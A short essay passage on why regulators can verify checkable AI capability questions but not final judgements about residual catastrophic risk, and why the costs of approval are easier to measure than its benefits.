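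That would work well for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a model can help a novice with a dangerous experiment, but less well for the final judgement that the residual risk is low enough. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the chimney and get the true figure. No instrument can show which of two reviewers is right if one estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000.

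In every industry, the burdens of approval are much easier to measure than its benefits. The Building Safety Regulator can report a median delay of 20 weeks, but it has no figure for how many fires it has prevented. A government that relies only on the available numbers will tend to conclude that it requires too much approval, even when it requires too little.
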